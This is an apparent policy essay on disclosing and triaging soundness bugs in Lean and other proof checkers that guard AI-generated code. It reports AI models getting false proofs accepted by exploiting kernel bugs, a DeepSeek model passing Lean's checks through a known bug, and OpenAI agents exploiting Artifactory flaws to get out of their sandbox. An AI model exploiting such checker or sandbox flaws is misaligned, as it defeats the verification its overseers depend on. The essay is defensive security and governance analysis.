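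There are good reasons to report these bugs publicly. Anyone who has built on a theorem wants to know at once if its proof may be invalid. The few people who understand a kernel well enough to repair it work for different universities and companies, and a public report reaches all of them. Until recently, there was also hardly anyone to hide a bug from, because a mathematician who proved False had nothing to gain except credit for the report.

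Public reporting has also led to quick fixes. The Collatz bug was fixed in an hour. In September, a developer opened a fix for the string-function bug about 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported it. Publicity brought help as well. In his postmortem on the Collatz bug, de Moura mentions a related case that Arthur Adjedj raised and further kernel mistakes that Daniel Selsam found at OpenAI. A private report might not have reached either of them.

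Lean's developers once considered a private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. In the 2023 thread that Böving started about an automatic vulnerability finder, Eric Wieser thought it was probably still worth turning on GitHub's private reporting feature, "even if we just ignore what's posted". According to Brossard, the feature was still off in August 2026.

### How word of the Collatz bug spread

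| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About July 21 | The nanoda project fixes a flaw that Jeremy Chen reported |
| July 25 | Kumar publishes the false disproof, which passes Lean and a week-old nanoda |
| July 28 | Gopinathan reports the kernel bug on Lean's public tracker, and the developers release version 4.32.2 with a fix |
| August 1 | De Moura publishes his postmortem |
| August 2 | Brossard posts a security advisory and requests a CVE |
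| August 10 | VulnCheck reserves a CVE number |
| August 20 | VulnCheck publishes the record |

Brossard's advisory went to a mailing list for open-source security. He noted in it that Lean had no `SECURITY.md`, the file in which a project explains how to report vulnerabilities, and said he was requesting a CVE himself. VulnCheck, an outside CVE Numbering Authority, issued one and credited him along with Kumar, Gopinathan and de Moura.

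The advisory was wrong about which Lean releases were available. Brossard called 4.31.0 the latest stable version at the time of the exploit and said that no stable release had the fix. But the release notes for 4.32.1 are dated July 22, three days before Kumar published his proof, and those for 4.32.2, which has the fix, are dated July 28. De Moura had also written the day before the advisory that new patch releases were out. Readers who followed Brossard's advice would have installed a nightly build, an automatic daily version meant mainly for testing, when a stable release with the fix was available. A project with its own security advisories could have published the right version number on the first day.

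It is unclear whether Lean has since added a reporting policy. De Moura's list of follow-up work includes tests, hardening, nanoda and support for outside experts, but not a private reporting channel. Trail of Bits describes its September report as an issue that the developers later closed, which suggests that it also used the public tracker.

VulnCheck published the Collatz record 23 days after the public report. Lean fixed Hulin's earlier kernel bug on July 22, and OSV dates its CVE record to August 24, 33 days later. During those weeks, adopters who relied on a scanner had no warning, while anyone who opened the tracker could find a short proof of False that worked on older versions.

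The Collatz bug was no longer secret on July 28, because Kumar's proof had been public for three days. A private report that day would have withheld only Gopinathan's short version, which made the flaw much easier to understand and copy.

### Had the model read about the second flaw?

Kumar's proof also needed the flaw in nanoda, which the nanoda project had fixed about four days before he published. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find the flaw had recently become available, so several people were likely to find it at about the same time.

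The model is unlikely to have learned of the report in training, because a model's training data normally ends months before its release and this report was only days old. The model would have had to come across it while working on the proof, for example through a web search or by reading nanoda's repository. If Kumar kept a complete log of the work, it should show whether this happened.

Breitner's explanation fits the other events of that summer. Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a different kernel bug days earlier, and Selsam's system found several more within days of the Collatz report. But those bugs were in the official kernel, and while they show that models could find such flaws, they don't show that Kumar's model found this one unaided.

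If the model had read the report, delaying publication might have kept this proof from getting past nanoda. If the model found the flaw by itself, that delay would have achieved nothing, and delaying the fix would have left nanoda's users worse off. Either way, anyone running the latest nanoda was safe. One ambiguous episode is too little to base a disclosure policy on, but a maintainer who publishes a report about a guardrail should assume an AI may read it the same day.

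### What a model can learn from public reports

The August 1 postmortem linked to six fixes for the mistakes that Selsam had found. The first stable release whose notes list them, 4.33.0, came out on August 10. One of the six fixed a soundness bug that survives export. For those nine days, anyone could read that fix, but an adopter who ran comparator with only the official kernel may have had no stable release containing it. De Moura had pointed out that nanoda caught all of these bugs, so adopters who read his post had a defence. A related kernel fix that he linked the same day did not reach a patch release until August 21. In the Lean (2026) notes for that release, 4.33.1, the developers encouraged everyone on 4.33.0 or earlier to upgrade.

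The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 identify which kernel bugs affect comparator users. These users need this information to decide how quickly to upgrade, but attackers can also use it to choose which fixes to study first. Leaving it out would probably hurt users more than attackers, because a capable model can often work out the bug from the code change that fixed it.

How much a public report helps an AI depends on how the AI gets access to it. An agent with web access can read a report as soon as it is published. Its operator can easily block the trackers of the tools that guard it, but copies of the report soon appear on mailing lists, in vulnerability databases and on social media. A model in a training run without internet access has only the information in its earlier training data, which mostly covers old versions. That information is still a danger to a company that trains against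 an old version of Lean, perhaps because an upgrade would break its existing proofs. DeepSeek's model used a bug to get past Lean's checks that the developers had already fixed in later releases. An embargo of 30 or 90 days would not protect such a company, because the old version stays vulnerable long after the embargo ends.

Finders can also publish part of a report and hold back the rest. According to Willis (2025), Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 in which it announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. The announcement names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, for instance, lists a report to Apple about "macOS Frameworks" on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28.

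Anthropic keeps a ledger that reveals less. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a code computed from the details. Nobody can feasibly recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that Anthropic had the same details when it posted the hash. After Anthropic reports the flaw, the ledger also shows its severity. The project's name appears only when the disclosure window closes, so adopters can't use the ledger to find out before then that the project has a flaw.

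Project Zero's notices are more useful to adopters, but they would be riskier for a proof assistant. Learning that macOS has an unfixed flaw barely narrows an attacker's search. A proof assistant's kernel is a small program, and models have already found bugs in Lean's kernel within days, so an attacker who read that somebody had reported a soundness bug in it would know roughly where to look and that the search was worth the effort.

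### Shorter deadlines

Both companies announced shorter deadlines in November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduces the deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others, starting with reports made on January 1, 2027. According to Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026), Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

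Anthropic reasons that the old window was based on the assumptions that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. Models can now help write fixes, and Anthropic says it is seeing more cases of someone else finding the same bug.

Suppose the chance that someone else finds a secret flaw is 0.1 per cent a day. The chance that someone finds it within 90 days is then about 9 per cent, so a long embargo is fairly safe. At 2 per cent a day, the chance is 84 per cent over 90 days, 45 per cent over 30 days and 13 per cent over a week. These rates are invented, since Anthropic doesn't publish its own, and many of the other finders would be honest. But if models do rediscover flaws this often, the main effect of a three-month embargo is to keep the flaw secret from the people who need to protect themselves.

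OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced a different policy in June of that year, citing the growing ability of AI systems. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI reports flaws privately, avoids public trackers by default and does not commit to strict timelines. It usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the maintainer doesn't respond. Maintainers may prefer this to a fixed deadline, but an adopter can't know how long a flaw that OpenAI has found will stay secret.

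The new deadlines would have made no difference to the Collatz bug. Suppose Gopinathan had found it himself and reported it privately on July 28, and Lean's developers had released the fix the same day, as they did. Project Zero would have published on August 27, 30 days after the fix. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which contains the new rules, the company also waits about 30 days after a patch to publish full technical details, down from 45. When maintainers fix a bug within hours, the wait after the fix matters far more than the deadline for fixing it.

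Severity ratings also affect how long a flaw stays secret. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree on severity. If a maintainer rated a proof checker's soundness bug Medium, as VulnCheck did for the Collatz bug, Anthropic would allow 45 days for a fix instead of 30. Under curl's October rules, the same rating would mean no embargo, because the project now asks people to report LOW and MEDIUM flaws in public. An old judgement that nobody would hit a bug by accident can therefore delay disclosure or make it immediate, depending on whose policy applies.

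Shorter deadlines also put pressure on maintainers who are already behind. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or 12 per cent. Many of the reports were probably recent, so the eventual share should be higher. Outside security firms did not check 3,225 of the reports before Anthropic sent them, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. The reports it has published include a high-severity flaw in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, and a medium-severity one in runc, which starts containers. Flaws in tools that adopters use as sandboxes are therefore in the same queue as other flaws.

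Anthropic has not always met its own 90-day deadline for publishing findings. The vulnerability company VulnCheck counted on its blog ten findings that had passed the deadline unpublished, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In its November announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extra time may well have helped the maintainers, but it also meant that adopters kept using software with serious flaws they had not heard about.

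### Should guardrail tools have embargoes?

Publishing a soundness bug does more harm when an AI's work depends on the tool. A short proof of False works immediately against every unpatched installation, and a model needs no further skill to use it. Many adopters need more than a few hours to upgrade because they have to test the new version and may have to recheck proofs they have already accepted. Maintainers can give adopters a chance to upgrade by releasing the fix first and withholding the details for a week or two.

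An open-source project's fix, however, is public as soon as the new version is out, and a fix to a proof kernel may be only a few lines long. A model that compares the two versions might find the flaw in an afternoon, and then the delay would help only adopters who upgrade at once. A longer embargo before the fix avoids this problem, but the developers then have to repair the kernel without help from people like Adjedj, and honest users keep relying on a kernel that the developers know is wrong.

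Embargoes also take work, which often falls on volunteers. Nick Wellnhofer was a volunteer who maintained libxml2, a library that many programs use to read XML files. In June 2025, he announced that he would no longer accept embargoes. He said he was spending several hours a week on security reports, most of them not critical, and that he would treat them like other bugs, making them public immediately and fixing them when he had time. His decision was reasonable. A company that uses a volunteer's code in a guardrail and wants the code's flaws kept quiet can pay somebody to handle the reports.

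An embargo for proof assistants need not cover many bugs. Last summer, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs that survive export. One of them, the Collatz bug, was already public when they heard of it, so a rule that kept only this kind of bug private until a stable release was out would have required a single embargo. Most other kernel bugs could stay on the public tracker because comparator stops them. The main difficulty would be sorting the reports, since people would privately submit many that didn't qualify, as has happened to curl's maintainers.

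Solver teams would find such a rule harder to follow. Wrong answers are more common in solvers, and whether one matters depends on the adopter's queries, so adopters would probably benefit more if the developers kept fixing these bugs in public.

An embargo cannot hide a flaw from the AI that found it. OpenAI's agents had already used an Artifactory flaw when OpenAI told JFrog about it in July. Until JFrog had a fix, only the restrictions on those agents could have stopped them from using it again.

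### Warning adopters early

Private notice works best when maintainers know who relies on their software. OpenVM is a system for proving that a program ran correctly. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe how their company's AI auditor found a critical soundness bug in one of OpenVM's libraries after scanning for more than nine hours. The bug let a dishonest prover pass a cryptographic check that should have failed. People at the company confirmed the finding and told the OpenVM team privately. By the time they published on July 17, every partner building on OpenVM had upgraded to the fixed version, as far as they knew.

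Lean's developers can't do this as easily, because anyone can download Lean without telling them. Linux has a similar problem, so Openwall, which hosts the list where Brossard posted his advisory, also runs a private list where people who find a flaw can warn Linux distributors before it becomes public. The list has traditionally limited embargoes to 14 days and admitted only organisations that distribute an operating system to outsiders. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI does that, so neither would obviously qualify, even if its sandboxes depend heavily on the Linux kernel. Google could join more easily because it also makes operating systems.

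A distributor may not get early warning about a proof assistant either. Red Hat's tracker entry for a soundness bug in Rocq, *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026), has a blank embargo field. Software created the entry on August 24, apparently from the public CVE record. Many adopters also install proof assistants directly from the developers, so a warning to distributors wouldn't reach them.

AI companies often learn of flaws early because they find so many of them. OpenAI knew about Selsam's kernel bugs before the public did, and Anthropic had early knowledge of the flaws in the eBPF verifier. Under OpenAI's policy, someone on its disclosure team checks whether the company uses the affected software and alerts the teams that do. That is a sensible rule for any company that finds flaws in tools it also uses to contain its models. Other adopters don't learn of a flaw early unless the finder tells them.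 Companies that use Anthropic's Mythos model through its Project Glasswing originally had to keep their findings within the programme. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had changed the terms to let them share findings with maintainers, regulators and others if they follow responsible-disclosure standards.

Instead of running a private list, a small project could take the simpler step of setting up a public mailing list for urgent releases only and announcing a few days ahead that a kernel fix is coming, without saying what it fixes. Stenberg did much the same before curl's October release. For a proof kernel, the notice period should be as short as possible, since the announcement would also prompt attackers to start looking for the bug. Two days might be enough for an adopter to find someone to install the update, and to stop accepting an AI's proofs automatically until it is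 installed.

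## Who should re-rate old bugs: maintainers, adopters and the law

Early warnings only help with new bugs. Suppose the maintainers of a proof checker closed a report in 2019 because nobody would hit the flaw by accident, and a company starts using the checker in 2026 to approve an AI's code. The maintainers don't know about the company, so they have no reason to reopen the report, and the company can't ask them to because it doesn't know the report exists.

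Maintainers often can't find out how people use their software. According to a presentation by Lean's developers, in June its editor extensions had more than 250,000 installations and over 9,000 GitHub projects depended on it. Neither number shows how many people use Lean as a guardrail. The developers of cvc5 know of one very large user. Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that the solver powers about a billion checks a day at AWS. But to re-rate an old bug, the developers would also have to know which theories and settings those checks use.

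### Maintainers, adopters or neither?

Maintainers can judge an old bug fastest because they know the code, and every adopter can use their review. If 1,000 adopters each spent a week on the same backlog, they would spend about 20 years in total on work the maintainers might finish in a month. Stenberg also argues that people who know the code should judge severity. Rocq's developers have come closest to such a review by recording a risk for each critical bug on their public list.

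But maintainers can't rate a bug for a use they don't know about, and few have time to re-rate bugs for each new use. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, told IT Brew (*Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech*, 2026) that the 500 most used open-source projects usually have "one to five developers" each. A team of that size would have little time for other work if it had to review its old reports every time somebody found a new use for its software.

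Adopters should arguably re-rate old bugs because they know how they use the tool and profit from that use. They can also change a risky setting or take the tool out of service, which maintainers can't do for them. FFmpeg's maintainers made a similar argument about money when they asked why Google searched volunteers' code for flaws without supplying fixes.

This case is strong for AWS, which sells a service that keeps AI agents within set boundaries and used Lean to prove that the service's policy language is correct. In an interview for Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, de Moura, who works for AWS, said of a Lean proof that "if it compiles, there are no counterexamples". Because AWS charges for a service that relies on this guarantee, it should be willing to look for soundness bugs, which can let a proof of a false statement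 compile.

However, not every adopter has a Lean expert on staff. A small company that reads about a missing check in the kernel's handling of type definitions may not know whether its own proofs could trigger the bug.

Some of the work on Lean suggests spending less effort on ranking bugs and more on designs in which no single bug decides the outcome. Lean now comes with several kernels, and de Moura asks users to run all of them and report any proof on which the kernels disagree. The strongest argument for this approach is that undiscovered bugs can't be ranked. A second barrier might have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, even though the Artifactory flaws they used were still unknown.

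Ranking is still necessary, and de Moura doesn't claim otherwise. Kumar's false proof got past two checkers, and Lean's developers still sort kernel bugs by whether comparator stops them. A good design reduces the number of old bugs that matter, but somebody still has to work out which ones get past every layer.

On balance, adopters should start the review and pay for it, because only they know that a review is due. Maintainers should tell them what each bug does and which precautions stop it. Small adopters could share the cost, for instance by jointly hiring one expert to review a kernel's backlog.

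### Sharing what each side knows

Maintainers can help adopters they have never met by publishing a list of the uses they support, as QEMU's developers do. A solver team could promise to treat a wrong "unsat" in arithmetic under default settings as a security bug, and state that the promise doesn't cover strings. An adopter whose rules involve strings, such as web addresses, would then know that it needs a second solver or its own bug review.

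For individual bugs, suppliers can publish a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) describes this as information about a product's status for a particular vulnerability. The status is "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". Because the format is machine-readable, a scanner can stop flagging a flaw that does no harm in a given product. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told StateTech (2026) that VEX changes the question from whether a component is present to "Does this vulnerability truly affect the product?"

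Lean's developers already state in their release notes whether a kernel bug affects comparator users. If they also published this information as VEX, a company's scanner could treat Hulin's bug and the Collatz bug differently, even though both have the same CVSS score.

Like an old priority, a "not affected" statement can go out of date. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) Status Justification Document* (2022, now archived) recommends standard reasons for the status, including that an adversary can't control the vulnerable code. A supplier might give that reason for a flaw that depends on unusual command-line options, since the customer's own staff choose them. The reason no longer holds once an AI agent chooses the options.

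Alrich (2023) raises a related problem in a blog post about suppliers who sell to both the Mayo Clinic and a local dry cleaner. The hospital faces more determined attackers, so a flaw that the dry cleaner can safely ignore may endanger the hospital. Alrich proposes that suppliers publish the reason for a vulnerability's status along with the status itself, so that customers can judge the reason. An adopter of a guardrail should read the reason and ask whether it would still be true if the attacker were the AI.

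VEX is also voluntary. According to CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023), most suppliers will decide on commercial grounds whether to publish a statement, while independent open-source developers may each make a personal choice. Since VEX statements normally refer to a CVE, a maintainer is unlikely to write one for a bug closed as an ordinary defect in 2019.

Adopters need their own list of those bugs. Many companies already keep a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a product. For a guardrail, the inventory should also record what each component is used to decide, which settings it runs with, and which of its low-priority bugs remain open. It has to include tools that other tools depend on. A company that checks code with Verus relies on Z3, and a Claude Code user on Linux relies on socat, though they may not have chosen or even heard of those programs.

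### Reviewing a backlog of 400 bugs

A hypothetical company lets an AI change its payments software. A program builds each change, runs a proof checker on it and accepts it if a second checker confirms the result. The first checker's public tracker has 400 unfixed bug reports that the maintainers ranked low priority. The figures here and below are invented.

The company first sets aside 230 reports about features and settings it doesn't use. Of the remaining 170, it finds that 130 can only cause a crash, a confusing message or the rejection of a good proof. It spot-checks a few of the bugs that reject good proofs, because Donaldson found that such bugs can also cause wrong approvals. The other 40 might let a bad proof through, and the company sorts them by the maintainers' reason for ranking them low.

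| Reason for the low rank | Bugs | What the company checks | Bugs that still matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users were unlikely to trigger it | 22 | Does the second checker reject the false proof? | 4 |
| An attacker would need special access | 12 | Does the AI have that access here? | 3 |
| It would do little harm | 6 | What does the company's program do with the wrong answer? | 2 |

The company ignores the maintainers' estimate for the 22 bugs that seemed unlikely, since the AI may search for whatever gets accepted. It tests each bug against the second checker, which misses four.

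Nine of the 12 bugs that need special access require a specially made compiled file. The company accepts only source files from the AI, so these nine bugs can't affect it. The other three require hostile code in the checker's process. The AI can supply that code because the company builds and checks each change in one step. Moving the check to a separate process protects against all three.

In the last group, two bugs make the checker print a warning but still report success. That was harmless when a person read the screen. The company's program checks only whether the checker reported success, so the company changes the program to reject any proof that comes with a warning.

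Only the four bugs that get past both checkers need a fix from the maintainers, so the company doesn't have to ask them to reconsider all 400. It can report the four privately, explain why its use of the checker makes them urgent, and offer a patch or money. Until the fixes arrive, it can have a person review any proof that uses the affected features.

If the first sort takes five minutes per report and each of the 40 remaining bugs takes half a day, one person needs about five weeks. An AI company can easily afford that, though a start-up might not be able to. Either would have to repeat part of the work whenever it turned on a new feature or gave the AI more access, but not for every release.

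In real trackers, many reports are labelled "low" with no reason given, and it is safest to assume that the maintainers thought an accident was unlikely. Backlogs also vary a lot in size, since a large program such as QEMU has far more code that could contain bugs than a proof assistant's kernel. A language model could do the first sort, but it should not be the model that the checker guards. The guarded model should never see the result, because a list of the four bugs that defeat both checkers would be extremely useful to an attacker.

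### Who has paid so far

AI companies have started to pay for the security of open-source software, including Lean. The table lists the main contributions, along with an earlier private donation for comparison.

| Date | Who paid | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko, a financier | Lean's development and its mathematical library | $10 million, half for each |
| February 2026 | Harmonic, an AI company | Lean's development | Not stated |
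| March 2026 | Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | Open-source security in general | $12.5 million |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, working with Trail of Bits | Finding and patching flaws in open-source projects | Not stated |
| July 2026 | Amazon | Lean's development | Not stated |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Daniel Selsam's help in finding Lean kernel bugs | Staff and computing time |

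The donations for Lean's development went to the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that employs many of Lean's developers. Amazon Science's *Amazon is investing in the Lean Focused Research Organization* calls Amazon's gift the largest in the organisation's history, so it was presumably more than Gerko's $5 million. The Lean FRO also spends its own money on checkers. Breitner supervised the work on con-leche there, and in August de Moura said the organisation was supporting outside experts who could find bugs or develop new kernels. He doesn't say in his posts how much any of this costs.

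AWS uses and funds Lean and employs its chief architect, de Moura. This largely solves the information problem for AWS, because de Moura already knows Lean's bugs and can learn how AWS uses it. Other adopters benefit from the fixes, but AWS has no particular reason to care about bugs in features that only those adopters use. Amazon says it left Lean in an independent organisation so that customers, auditors and regulators could inspect the tools.

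The $12.5 million fund covers far more software. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on March 17, and two of its security projects, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money. AWS contributed $2.5 million. If the fund were split equally among the 500 projects on Kroah-Hartman's list, each would get $25,000, which pays for about two months of a developer's time at $150,000 a year.

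Most of this money is for new flaws. AWS wants the fund to help projects keep pace with the vulnerabilities that AI models are reporting. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which OpenAI's models look for flaws, and security engineers review the findings and help with patches to avoid adding to maintainers' work. Both are sensible, but neither pays anyone to reread an old report that the maintainers closed with "unlikely by accident". The programme's engineers could also reread such reports for the tools that AI companies use as guardrails.

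### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and hardware that companies supply commercially in the EU. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027, but since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities when they learn that somebody is exploiting a flaw in one of their products. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available.

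This duty doesn't require manufacturers to search their older products for bugs, and reporting is not retroactive, according to *CRA reporting obligations* by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer learns of an attack, which can be through a customer's complaint or a news story.

It is also unclear whether the duty covers attacks by AI models. Under the Act, it applies only when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. An AI that gets a false proof accepted during training may not be an "actor", and its developer owns the system. The July incident raises the same question. If OpenAI's agents had used the flaws in Artifactory after September 11, JFrog, which sells it, would have had to decide whether agents OpenAI was running on its own network counted as malicious. A cautious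 manufacturer would probably report such an attack anyway.

The rules for 2027 come closer to requiring a review of old bugs. A company that sells a coding agent with a built-in sandbox, for example, will have to assess the risks of the product's intended use and any "reasonably foreseeable use". It must update that assessment as appropriate for as long as it supports the product, normally at least five years. It must also exercise due diligence over the components it builds in, including free ones, and list at least the top-level components. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it has written.

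The Act also prohibits the company from selling the agent with a "known exploitable" vulnerability. A flaw is exploitable under the Act if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions, so the chance of triggering it by accident is irrelevant. If the sandbox's maintainers ranked an old bug low because they thought it unlikely to occur, the company can't rely on that ranking. The Act's definitions don't settle whether a report on a public tracker makes a bug "known" to a company that never read it. The Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act isn't legally binding, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

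The law requires much less of the people who write free software. Individual volunteers are outside its scope, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the software company noze. Organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use count as "stewards". They must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must also report exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in development, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). Stewards don't face administrative fines.

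The Lean FRO might count as a steward. Under the Act's preamble, regular funding from manufacturers that build a component into their products is a sign that the component is meant for commercial use. Amazon funds Lean, but mostly uses it to prove things about its products, which may not count as building Lean into them. If the Lean FRO is a steward, it will need a written policy on handling vulnerabilities, and Brossard couldn't find one in August.

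This division of duties is roughly the right one, because it puts most of the work on companies that sell products. But it misses several important guardrails:

- **Tools for internal use.** The Act covers products that companies supply to others. A laboratory that builds a sandbox to test its own models, as OpenAI did, isn't selling the sandbox.
- **Cloud services.** The EU regulates many of these under a separate directive on network security. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks may therefore fall outside the Act.
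- **Tools that approve a product but aren't part of it.** If a company uses Lean to check an AI's code and then ships only the code, Lean won't be on the list of components. A regulator could still argue that the company's risk assessment should include Lean, since the assessment has to guide development as well as the finished product.

The Act lists hypervisors and container runtimes, which are used for sandboxing, as "important" products, but it doesn't list proof assistants or solvers. Manufacturers of important products generally need an outside security assessment, though makers of open-source versions can assess themselves if they publish the technical documentation. A coding agent doesn't become an important product just because it contains a hypervisor.

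The EU's AI Act fills only part of the gap. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks and protect those models against attack, which gives providers good reason to examine their own sandboxes. It doesn't require them to review a solver's old bug reports, and it puts no duty on the solver's maintainers. For AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity rules. This simplifies compliance for manufacturers but leaves the same tools uncovered.

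Under the Cyber Resilience Act, anyone may voluntarily report a vulnerability, an incident or a near miss to the authorities. A company whose model got Lean to accept a false proof during training could therefore file a report without deciding whether the model was a malicious actor. The company should also write to Lean's developers, who could fix the bug.
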